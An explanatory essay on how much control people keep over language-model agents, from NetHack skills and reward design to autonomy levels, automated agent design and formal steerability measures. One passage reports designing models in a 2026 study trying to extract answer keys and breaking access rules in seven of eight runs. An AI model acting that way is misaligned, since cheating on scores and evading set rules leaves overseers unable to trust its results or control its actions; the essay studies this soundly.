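# Designing agents with language models: how much control do people gain over sequential decisions?

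## How agents are built, and where a language model can enter

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. A robot that tidies a kitchen is an agent, and so is a program that plays a video game. Agents are hard to build because their decisions are sequential. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and the outcome that matters may come thousands of steps later. For decades, engineers built agents by writing rules for them or by letting them learn from trial and error. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, added another way. A person can describe the desired behaviour in ordinary words and have a model turn the description into rewards, code or plans that drive the agent, or can give the model a goal and let it act by itself. How much control people have depends on which parts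 of the agent the language model supplies.

### A dungeon as a decision problem

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, illustrates these difficulties, and researchers have used it heavily. The player starts at the top of a dungeon with more than 50 levels and must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back up, and offer it to a god on the last of five final levels. Players call this ascending. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gave learning agents access to the unmodified game. At each step, the agent receives the map as symbols, the hero's health and other statistics, the inventory, and the latest text message. It then chooses one of 93 primitive actions, the smallest moves the game accepts. These consist of 16 movements and 77 commands such as eating, kicking or praying.

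The program generates random levels for every new game, so an agent can't win by memorising a sequence of keys. Death ends the game permanently, and the consequences of a choice may appear only much later. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa's Island, which the hero can reach only by crossing water. Water rusts metal weapons and wipes scrolls blank, and a kraken may drown the hero. A can of grease protects against all of this, but a cursed can makes the hero's hands slippery, and the hero drops the weapon. Medusa's gaze then kills on sight, so the hero needs a mirror, or a towel to use as a blindfold. An agent may have walked past that towel thousands of steps earlier, when nothing on the screen gave a reason to pick it up.

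The standard formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write it as five items, ⟨S, A, R, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states, or complete descriptions of the situation, and A is the set of actions. R is the reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. The term p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, fixes how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state; it is the agent's rule of behaviour, whether a neural network learned it or a programmer wrote it. From time t onward the agent collects the return

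Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

and reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return. NetHack does not quite fit the model, since the agent never sees the full state. Its policy has to work from the history of what it has observed and done so far.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 10,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005%. Expert wins in NetHack usually take tens of thousands of turns.

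The formalism does not specify the reward function R, so whoever chooses it decides what the agent is for, sometimes unintentionally. In NetHack, the reward that matches the goal of the game is 1 for ascending and 0 for everything else, but a beginner agent would never receive the 1. Küttler and colleagues therefore recommended using the in-game score instead, while warning that expert players can win with a deliberately low score. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) compared their agent from *MaestroMotif*, a system that builds agents from verbal descriptions, with several that maximised score. The score maximisers earned many points but rarely reached the places, or had the interactions with shopkeepers and altars, that experienced players care about.

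Even a well-chosen reward leaves two learning problems. The first is exploration, or deciding which experience to gather. An agent that presses keys at random will hardly ever find a shop, let alone the Amulet, so it has little to learn from. The second is credit assignment, or working out which past choices caused a result. If the hero dies on turn 9,000, the cause may be the last move or a meal on turn 6,000. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, attributes the poor performance of agents that learn NetHack from scratch to rare rewards, difficult credit assignment, the game's extreme length and its randomness.

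### Skills

One remedy is to let the agent decide less often. A skill is a reusable policy for a short stretch of behaviour. It is usually formalised as an option, which has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The start rule I(s) is 1 if the skill may begin in state s and 0 otherwise. The policy π(a | s) picks primitive actions while the skill runs. The stop rule β(s) is the probability that the skill ends when the agent reaches s. A fighting skill in NetHack might start whenever a monster stands next to the hero, choose where to strike on each turn, and stop when the monster is dead or the hero's health drops.

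A higher-level policy, called the policy over skills, decides which skill runs next. In the common call-and-return arrangement, it picks a skill, lets it run until its stop rule is met, and then picks again. The reward for picking a skill is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects while that skill runs. This arrangement can reduce hundreds of key presses to a handful of decisions, which makes both exploration and credit assignment easier.

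Relying on skills makes the agent less flexible. Klissarov and colleagues point out in their overview that some policy is always optimal when the agent uses only primitive actions, but a fixed set of skills may rule that policy out. Their example is a skill for opening doors that fails on a door that sticks and needs a jiggle.

People who work with language-model agents often also use "skill" to mean a file of written instructions that the model reads before acting. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these files, which only provide advice, from skills in its own sense, which are policies that act in the environment.

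### What designers did by hand

Before language models, people had to supply the rewards, the skills and the rules for combining them. In 2021, the most effective way to do this for NetHack was to program everything by hand. In that year's NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, hand-written programs beat neural networks by more than a factor of four in median score. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) describes eleven strategies in the best program, AutoAscend, for goals such as fighting monsters, choosing safe food and exploring a level. A global controller checked hand-written conditions at every step to choose which strategy should act, so it was a policy over skills in the form of if-then rules. AutoAscend's makers could read and change every rule, which is about as much control as a designer can have. But each new behavior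 they wanted required more programming by someone who knew both the code and the game.

Writing a reward function takes less work than writing a program that plays the game. Küttler and colleagues used reward functions to define seven starter tasks, including reaching the staircase, collecting gold and finding the Oracle. In their main experiments, they trained each agent for a billion steps. A designer who changes the reward has to train the agent again, and cannot give instructions to the trained policy.

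The remaining source of behaviour was demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to copy recorded choices. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes training as minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state and action, which is small when the policy π gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) is a large collection of NetHack recordings made for this purpose. Piterbarg and colleagues added some three billion recorded steps of play by the program AutoAscend, each labelled with the strategy the program was using. A network that learned the labels as well as the actions scored 40% higher on average than one that learned the actions alone, but it still fell well short of AutoAscend. Demonstrations also give a designer only indirect control over behaviour, through the choice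 of whom to copy.

### Four places for a language model

Surveys classify the newer work in different ways. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) distinguishes models that serve as the agent, the planner or the source of reward, and does not place *MaestroMotif* in any of these categories. For questions of control, it is more useful to classify the work by what the model outputs: an action, a judgement, a program or the name of a skill.

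**Actions.** In the simplest design, the model receives each observation and chooses the next move. The person who writes the prompt states the goal, and the model decides everything the prompt leaves open, including how to pursue that goal. For a long time this design worked badly in NetHack. The best early result on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page is from OpenAI's o1-preview, which averaged 1.57% progress on a scale where ascending counts as 100%. Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 later models on primitive actions and measured an average of 0.69% on a related progress measure.

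On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. The blogger Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, had expected that a win would need a harness, the software that connects a model to the game, painstakingly built by hand. Astra built the harness itself, including helper programs for tedious stretches, and won on its third attempt. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, attribute such wins partly to lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters, and Astra did play a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier choices. Its win shows that a language model can finish the game, but not that it can do so reliably.

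When a language model acts on its own, a person can in principle interrupt it at any moment. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four of Google's agents one instruction, which was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final boss of the building game Minecraft. The researchers watched the run on a live dashboard and could have paused or stopped it, but had no reason to. The agents took just over 27 hours to win, died 605 times and wrote 2,783 programs. Correcting such a run halfway is harder than stopping it, because the observer first has to understand what four agents are doing and why.

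**Judgements.** A language model can also judge recorded situations instead of choosing actions. The designer describes a behaviour, the model compares pairs of situations and marks which one fits the description better, and a reward function learns from the marks. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn that reward. The designer decides what the agent is for, though the model fills in whatever the description leaves vague, such as how much risk still counts as "surviving". Before and during training, the designer can reword the description or check which situations earn high reward. After training, the language model plays no part in the agent's choices, and a policy that learned from a single reward has no settings for the user to adjust.

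**Programs.** Instead of marking examples, the model can write the reward function as code, as in the systems Eureka and Text2Reward. A designer can then read the formula and change a line before training starts. If the model writes the controller itself, the agent may need no training, and a person can edit the program between runs. This seems to offer the kind of control AutoAscend gave its designers, with less labour. But it depends on someone reading the code, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of Astra's harness.

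**Names of skills.** Finally, the model can serve as the policy over skills. SayCan did this for robots in 2022. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to NetHack with an agent named NetPlay, whose model picks from predefined skills. Cupiał and colleagues provide a library of 78 such skills, written in readable Python, with names like "explore", "fight_melee" and "leave_shop". In this design, the agent's purpose comes from both the designer, who fixes what it can do by supplying the skills, and the person who states its current task. The end of each skill is a natural moment for a person to step in, and in Cupiał and colleagues' library a skill also ends early if the hero loses health. In their overview, Klissarov and colleagues expect people to follow and correct an agent more easily at this level, where an action is something an onlooker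 can understand, such as "reach the stairs", rather than a list of joint forces.

Systems often combine these roles. *MaestroMotif* uses a language model to judge behaviour, to write code and, through that code, to select skills.

### The designer's control and the user's

It matters whether an agent's designer or its user has control. Before deployment, the designer specifies what the agent should be able to do and how it should behave. The user then gives the finished agent a task. One person may hold both roles, but a designer can change rewards, skills and rules and can retrain the agent, while a user normally controls it only through a sentence or two of instructions.

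Suppose a user asks for the hero to win NetHack without ever wearing armour, one of the voluntary handicaps that players call conducts. If putting on armour is a separate skill, the model can follow the instruction by never calling it. If the designer's exploring skill puts on whatever armour it finds, the instruction has no effect, and only the designer can fix the agent. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this limit of *MaestroMotif*, saying that a designer who describes the skills must consider which behaviours people will eventually want. At the other extreme, in the Astra run, Kenny supplied a goal and the model did the designer's work. Kenny lost no control he had wanted to keep, but nobody had specified how the agent should play.

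*MaestroMotif* appeared when language models could barely leave the first levels of the dungeon. In their closing discussion, Klissarov and colleagues argue that models that cannot carry out a task on their own can still work with people to design agents that can, and that this collaboration let their system reach "untapped levels of controllability for sequential decision making".

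## The argument for people as designers, and the argument for autonomy

Klissarov and colleagues introduce their case for this collaboration with two imaginary people. Bob wants to become a versatile AI researcher and asks Alice, who is one, for advice. She tells him to practise deriving equations, writing code, running experiments, writing papers and giving talks. She could have dictated code, or even told him which keys to press, but that would have taken her longer and helped him in only one situation. Klissarov and colleagues want people to be able to brief an AI system the way Alice briefs Bob.

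The argument for people as designers has four premises. People know things about the domain and their own goals that the system does not. A language model can turn their descriptions into working behaviour. Writing descriptions takes less work than building the agent by hand. And since people write the descriptions, they continue to decide the agent's purpose.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim about labour is plausible, at least compared with earlier methods. In systems such as SayCan, specialists had to collect data for each skill, write heuristics or tune rewards. A paragraph of description is much quicker to write. But someone still has to check how the model interpreted it, and researchers seldom count those hours. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that evaluations usually measure the agent's accuracy and ignore the burden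 on the people who work with it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people contribute useful knowledge. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5 at giving instructions. The instructor saw a picture of an animal and an attempt to draw it in code, and wrote a request for changes. GPT-5 then rewrote the code. After 15 rounds, independent human raters judged how closely each drawing matched the picture. Drawings from the first rounds scored about the same whoever gave the instructions. By the last round, the drawings directed by people scored about one and a half standard deviations higher than those directed by GPT-5, which had become worse. People's instructions averaged 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755, but limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help it. Results were best when people gave the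 instructions and the model chose which version to keep.

Both instructors were looking at the same target, so people had no private knowledge of the goal. They were better at noticing what was wrong with the current drawing and saying what to change next, which a later model could learn to do. Part of the advantage may last longer, though, because the raters were also people. If success depends on how something looks to people, then people start with an advantage in judging it. GPT-5's ratings hardly differed between the two sets of drawings.

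The premise about translation is the hardest to judge in general, since any description leaves things out. Zou and colleagues point out that people's instructions are often underspecified, and that an agent without the relevant context may misread them. The premise about purpose depends on this one, because if the model fills the gaps with choices the designer would have rejected, the designer has not decided what the agent does.

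### People as a remedy for weak models

One reason to involve people is that models cannot yet do the job alone. Call this the weakness argument. Zou and colleagues give a full version of it. Agents acting alone make things up and misinterpret ambiguous goals, and the law has no settled answer to who is responsible when they cause harm. Zou and colleagues therefore want people to supply missing information, correct mistakes and take over when the stakes are high. They write the trade-off as

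U = V·S − Cₕ − Cₑ

where U is the usefulness of the whole system, V is the value of a completed task, S is the success rate, Cₕ is the cost of people's involvement and Cₑ is the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement, h*, is whatever amount makes U largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a completed task is worth 100. An agent working alone succeeds 60% of the time and its errors cost 30 per task on average, so U = 60 − 30 = 30. With a supervisor who costs 15, it succeeds 90% of the time and its errors cost 5, so U = 90 − 15 − 5 = 70, and the supervisor is well worth paying. Now suppose a better model succeeds 95% of the time alone, with errors costing 3, so U = 95 − 3 = 92. Supervision raises its success rate to 97% and lowers the cost of errors to 2, but U falls to 80 because the supervisor still costs 15.

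Zou and colleagues accept this consequence. They answer critics who find human feedback slow, unreliable or expensive by arguing that unsupervised errors can cost far more, and that an agent can save its questions for critical decisions. But in three of their four replies they also expect h* to fall as AI improves. They are defending an order of events, in which human-agent systems should "precede" autonomy, as their subtitle puts it.

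In games, the argument that models are too weak to do without human designers is already losing force. *MaestroMotif* argued in 2024 that language models had difficulty with low-level control, and that people and reinforcement learning could get them past it. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack with a harness it had written itself, and four Gemini agents finished Minecraft on a single instruction. These results show that models can do such things without a human designer, though most still can't do them reliably or cheaply. Even Astra needed three attempts, and the models that Cupiał and colleagues tested on primitive actions barely progressed. The weakness argument therefore still applies to a designer who has to use a smaller model, but it will stop applying as models improve, and it no longer applies to the strongest models in some domains.

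Astra's helper programs do much the same job as skills. Breaking a long task into reusable pieces was evidently still useful, but a person no longer had to do it.

### People as the ones who decide

Zou and colleagues' formula takes V as given. Someone has to decide what counts as a completed task and how much it is worth, and a higher success rate doesn't settle that. This leads to a different reason for involving people, the authority argument, which is that people should decide what an agent does however capable it is. Someone who hires a brilliant architect still expects to choose how many bedrooms the house has. The argument doesn't depend on models being weak, and it arguably becomes more important as they get stronger, because a more capable agent can do more things that nobody asked for.

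*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. On this definition, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and a more capable model does not force them to choose more. An excellent agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a mediocre one that processes calculations in the background all day without supervision.

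To show this, Feng and colleagues vary only the user's role, keeping the model, its tools and the user's request the same. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
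| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edits the plan, does some tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for preferences along the way | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approves or refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the logs, uses an emergency off-switch |

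Feng and colleagues see uses for both low and high levels of autonomy. At level 1 or 2, people can learn by doing the work themselves. Level 4 suits jobs with many low-stakes decisions. Even level 5 can make sense in a closed environment such as a simulation, or when the material is so complex that a user who intervened would only introduce mistakes.

The levels are less helpful for judging the designer's role, because they describe only the user's. A *MaestroMotif* agent pursues its task with no further human input, which puts it near the top of the scale even though its designer described every skill it has. An agent built entirely by a model could get the same rating. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so a low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee that a person is in charge.

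They propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it with no user involvement, then increase that involvement each round until the agent passed a chosen success threshold. This test measures how much help the agent needs. If a developer swapped in a stronger model and left the user's role unchanged, the agent might need less help and move up a level, so the test partly merges capability and autonomy, which the essay sets out to separate.

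Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose controlling agents through the model's internal activity instead. They treat agency as distinct from intelligence, with three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Their proposed "agency sliders" would measure each dimension from the network's internal activity and increase or decrease that activity while the model runs. Regulators could then cap the agency of even a very capable system in a sensitive setting. The idea still needs empirical testing. If it worked, limits on an agent would not depend on the agent following written instructions.

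That dependence is the weak point of the authority argument. The argument concerns who ought to decide, but a designer can have the right to decide and still have no effect. Feng and colleagues worry about this at level 4, where users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever the agent presents. Similarly, a designer can write a page of skill descriptions and have little effect if the trained agent behaves much the same regardless of what they wrote. The argument therefore needs evidence that what people specify governs what agents do.

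### The case for autonomy

The classic objection to building human knowledge into AI systems comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the same pattern has recurred throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Then progress levels off, and eventually a breakthrough comes from people who rely instead on search and learning with far more computation. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

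Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project, the available computation seems fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. He adds that the world is endlessly complex, so people can never build in enough of what they know about it. He wants agents that can make discoveries themselves, rather than agents with people's existing discoveries built in.

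NetHack fits this pattern well. Hand-written programs performed best in 2021, but the first of these systems to win the game was Astra, a general-purpose model that nobody had given a strategy. Astra had presumably learned from a lot of human writing about NetHack, but no one had turned that knowledge into rules for it. A designer who lists the skills an agent should have is doing what Sutton warns against, even if a language model does the programming.

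Sutton's history, however, is about how to reach a goal, not how to choose one. The chess program that beat Kasparov searched for winning positions, but people had told it what winning was. The lesson therefore counts heavily against the claim that people should supply knowledge of the domain, and hardly at all against the claim that they should say what they want. But a description of a skill usually contains both domain knowledge and a statement of what people want. *MaestroMotif* includes a skill for trading with shopkeepers. By asking for it, the designers said that trade matters to them, and also guessed that trading is a sensible part to divide the game into. A better learner might find a better way to divide the game and still trade whenever someone asked it to.

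People are also slow, and they may write poor specifications. They forget cases, change their minds and disagree with each other. Zou and colleagues concede that human feedback can be noisy, biased or wrong. If a model can propose skills, test them overnight and keep what works, waiting for a person to think of them looks like a waste of time.

### Models that design agents

Models now do this kind of work. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes ADAS, an early system in which one model writes the code for new agents, tests them and adds them to an archive that it draws on for the next attempt. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that automatic changes to a coding agent's harness raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7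 to 77.0 with the same underlying model.

The most relevant results here are from *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used five benchmarks where each choice affects the next, including household tasks, online shopping and a crafting game. The ADIAS system improves an agent over ten rounds. In each round, a model reads records of the agent's attempts and diagnoses recurring failures. The system keeps a list of these failures, what it has tried against each, and whether that worked. It then picks a few failures, chooses an earlier version of the agent to start from, and rewrites at most three of its components. In the crafting game, one fault was that the agent used the command "get quartz" when the game required "get 1 quartz". ADIAS found and fixed this problem, while a variant without the list of failures never located it.

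Agents designed by ADIAS averaged 78.4 across the five benchmarks, against 52.2 for a hand-designed agent running on the same model. The gap is large, but the hand-designed agent was a standard design with a memory added, not the product of months of expert work. Four rival automatic methods averaged between 20.4 and 62.6, and two of them did worse than the hand-designed agent. ADIAS begins by searching for public information about the task. When Jiang and colleagues removed that step, the score on the crafting game dropped from 91 to 61, so some of what looks like machine design is human knowledge that ADIAS looked up.

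Other comparisons are less favorable to automation. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for one of five domains. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and domain beat the human-made baseline on average. The clearest win was on Terminal-Bench, where the agent built by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.393 against the baseline's 0.326. Results also varied widely between runs. These models are older than Astra, so the count is better evidence about the first half of 2026 than about today. The best designs were simple. On the terminal and software tasks, they were short loops with a few tools and a reminder to check the work before finishing. This fits Sutton's argument better than it fits the case for elaborate agent designs.

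*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic harness redesign with other ways of using a comparable budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, redesign did no better than simple ways of giving the model more computation per task. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, however, redesigning the harness for the specific task beat a search baseline by 80% on the same budget. Automated design may therefore help most with the kind of problem that interests designers of game-playing agents.

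Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, suggest that people should still supply the overall plan, borrowing it from psychology or established algorithms. For instance, one model might break a problem down, another solve the parts and a third combine the answers. They argue that even an automatic search needs a good starting point, and that a design people recognise is easier to understand. But they also note that newer reasoning models can often break problems down by themselves. Their point about understanding is stronger, since a person who can't follow a design will find it hard to correct.

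In all these experiments, people still set the target. ADIAS could rewrite any part of the agent but had no access to the scoring program, and Lu and colleagues kept their answer keys in a separate container. In their main experiment, an auditor flagged five runs in which the designing model tried to cheat, for example by extracting the correct answers, but technical barriers prevented any attempt from raising a score. In a separate trial, they withheld the access key that the new agent would need, and the designing model broke the rules in seven of eight runs. So a model that takes over the design work may also try to get around the rules people set for it. This supports the authority argument's concern and suggests that written rules alone are not enough.

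These studies measure how well the finished agent does on one fixed score, and don't test whether a person could make it behave differently. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) expects models to absorb many of the improvements that now come from better harnesses, but thinks someone will still have to specify goals and context. If she is right, fully automating the design would reduce how much people have to build but not how much they have to decide.

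### What each side should expect to see

If the weakness argument is right, human design loses value as models improve. On the same task, the lead of a person-designed agent over a self-designed one should shrink with a stronger model. If the lead stays the same across several generations of models, people must be doing something other than making up for the models' missing ability. If Sutton's argument is right, the lead will not only shrink but turn negative, because skills that people chose will stop a strong model from finding better ones.

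The authority argument holds only if changing the description changes the agent's behaviour in the way described, and if this remains true with stronger models. It doesn't imply anything about scores. The best tests are requests that make the agent do worse by the usual measure, such as winning NetHack without armour. An agent that ignores such a request fails the test even if it wins the game.

An advocate of autonomy can accept all of that and still doubt that people need to design anything. A general agent, told in one sentence what someone wants, might comply as faithfully as an agent whose skills that person described one by one. People could then keep their authority without doing the design work. To test this, an experimenter would have to give both agents the same unusual requests and score obedience separately from success.

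## What controllability means, and how to define it formally

Scoring obedience separately from success requires a definition of obedience that an agent can't meet merely by being strong. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, offers a starting point. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use language models to help design controllers and use ideas from control theory to steer language models.

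### Reaching a state and finding the way there

In control theory, a system has a state, which changes over time, and an input, which someone chooses. The system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target state, some sequence of inputs drives it from one to the other in finite time. Take a cart on a frictionless track. Its state consists of its position x and its speed v, and the input u is a push:

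xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + uₜ

If the cart starts at rest at position 0, two pushes u₀ and u₁ leave it at position u₀ with speed u₀ + u₁. A push of 5 followed by a push of −5 leaves it standing still at position 5. Two pushes can bring the cart to any combination of position and speed, so it is controllable. Controllability guarantees only that the cart can reach each combination. The cart cannot stay at position 5 while moving at speed 3, for example, and it may not be able to take the route someone would prefer.

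The equations that prove a suitable input exists for the cart also give that input, but with a language model, where the input is text, knowing that a suitable prompt exists may not tell us how to find it. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call an output reachable if some prompt produces it. They took passages from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for the next token. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, they found such a prompt at least 97% of the time. Some tokens that the model had rated among the least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

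An optimisation algorithm, not a person, found those prompts by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that helped, with no requirement that the result make sense. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single Transformer (the type of network behind language models), of fixed and finite size, that can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. The theorem doesn't limit how hard that prompt is to find, and finding it might be as hard as writing the program. If controllability requires only that the right prompt exists, a model can count as fully controllable even when its users can't find the prompts they need.

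Sometimes a model can produce the wanted output but rarely does. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite texts, for example to make them harder to read and slightly longer, and measured how far each result was from the request. The closest of four attempts by a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, beat single attempts by every larger model they tested. Each further doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031, on a scale where random rewriting scored 0.770.

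### Estimating what a model can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) offers a way to estimate the reachable outputs of any generative model without looking inside it. The tester first chooses a set of opening prompts, a distribution from which to draw inputs, and a readout, which is a program that turns each reply into a measurement such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then divides this scale into N bins, because hitting an exact value is too strict a requirement. For one opening prompt, it draws m random inputs, runs the dialogue with each, and records the bins the replies land in as the estimated reachable set. It repeats this for k opening prompts, and the bins reached from all of them form the estimated controllable set.

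The number of runs follows from a short argument. If a bin comes up with probability at least p in each run, then m runs all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one of them is no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N runs in any case. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 180 runs. The number of opening prompts has a similar bound,

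k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where α is the share of opening prompts that may fail to reach a value, ε is the tolerance for values that the estimate includes wrongly, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that tolerance. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ_C = 0.05, the tester needs 51 opening prompts. That makes 9,180 runs altogether, for an overall confidence of about 90%.

These guarantees assume only that the measurement has a bounded range, but they hold only for the chosen openings, inputs and readout. The choice of inputs matters a great deal, because a bin that only a very rare prompt can reach falls below the threshold p and isn't covered. This makes the test stricter than a search for magic words. It may also be more relevant to people, because if the inputs resemble what people write, the estimate describes what their requests can bring about. It doesn't identify which request to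 make, a question Cheng and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

A model can also reach a value without being able to reach it on request. If it ignored its instructions and replied with random formality, it would eventually land in every bin and so count as controllable. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how far the result was from the request. In their tests of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of the formality scale that a model could reach kept growing with size. But the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random replies would miss by 0.33. Adding examples to the prompt helped. With five examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, with a median error of 0.09. Feedback such as "too formal" often made models overshoot in the other direction.

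All of these language models are small by current standards, so their error sizes may not be representative of the strongest models. But coverage and faithfulness are defined differently, so the distinction between them applies to models of any size.

### Splitting the shortfall in two

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, put the person into the definition. They represent what someone wants by a reward function r, which scores every possible output. Let X be the set of all conceivable outputs, and S the producible set, which contains the outputs that the model is able to make. Write r*(X) and r*(S) for the best scores available in each set, and h for the output the person actually ends up with. The total shortfall is r*(X) − r(h). Subtracting r*(S) and adding it back gives

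r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the value lost because the model can't make anything better. The second is the steerability gap, the value lost because the person didn't get the best thing the model can make. Neither can be negative, since S is part of X and h is part of S. Suppose someone wants a picture of their late dog. The best conceivable picture scores 100, the best the model could draw scores 80, and the one the person gets by prompting scores 50. The producibility gap is 20 and the steerability gap is 30. A better way of giving instructions could recover the 30 even if the model didn't get better at drawing.

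Both gaps have to be averaged over the many things people want. Both are needed because the steerability gap doesn't measure whether a system can produce what people want. If a system can produce only one output, h is always the best thing in S, so the steerability gap is zero for everyone. A vending machine that sells only cola is perfectly steerable in this sense, but useless to anyone who wants tea. Vafa and colleagues produced a milder version of this effect with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, by limiting the random seeds it could start from. With fewer seeds, people got closer to their target pictures, but the model became worse at matching pictures from other systems.

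The steerability gap is hard to measure directly because nobody knows the best output a model could have made. Vafa and colleagues therefore sample an output from the model and ask people to recreate it. Since the model can produce this target, any remaining distance between the target and people's best attempt is the steerability gap. In their user study, people often failed to get close. The result depends on the people as well as the model, because h reflects how well they write prompts and how many attempts they have.

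### From outputs to behaviour

An agent's output is a trajectory, the sequence of everything it observes and does from start to finish, and it depends heavily on chance. The same NetHack agent with the same instructions may win in one dungeon and starve in another. This makes the producible set S hard to define. If S contained every possible trajectory, a program that pressed random keys would have almost no producibility gap, because it might win by luck.

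For agents, then, the producible set should contain policies, and the comparison should use averages over chance. Let r(τ) be the score that a person gives to trajectory τ, and let J(π) be its expected value when the agent follows policy π. If Π is the set of policies that the agent can be brought to follow by some instruction or design, and π_h is the one that the person actually gets, then

total shortfall = [best J over all policies − best J over Π] + [best J over Π − J(π_h)]

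Since r scores the whole trajectory, it can depend on how the agent behaved as well as where it ended up. A player who wants to win without armour can give a low score to every game in which the hero wore any.

When an agent acts only through skills, those skills limit Π. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which introduced options, illustrates this with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two skills, one for walking to each of its two exits. When the goal is in a hallway, an agent that plans with these eight skills finds the best route after two rounds of calculation, because it plans room by room rather than square by square. When the goal is in the middle of a room, no plan made of these skills can deliberately stop there. Movement in the grid is unreliable, so an agent that learned with only the hallway skills sometimes reached the goal by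 chance while moving back and forth between exits. Adding the four primitive movements let the agent stop at the goal deliberately, and planning was still much faster than with the primitive movements alone.

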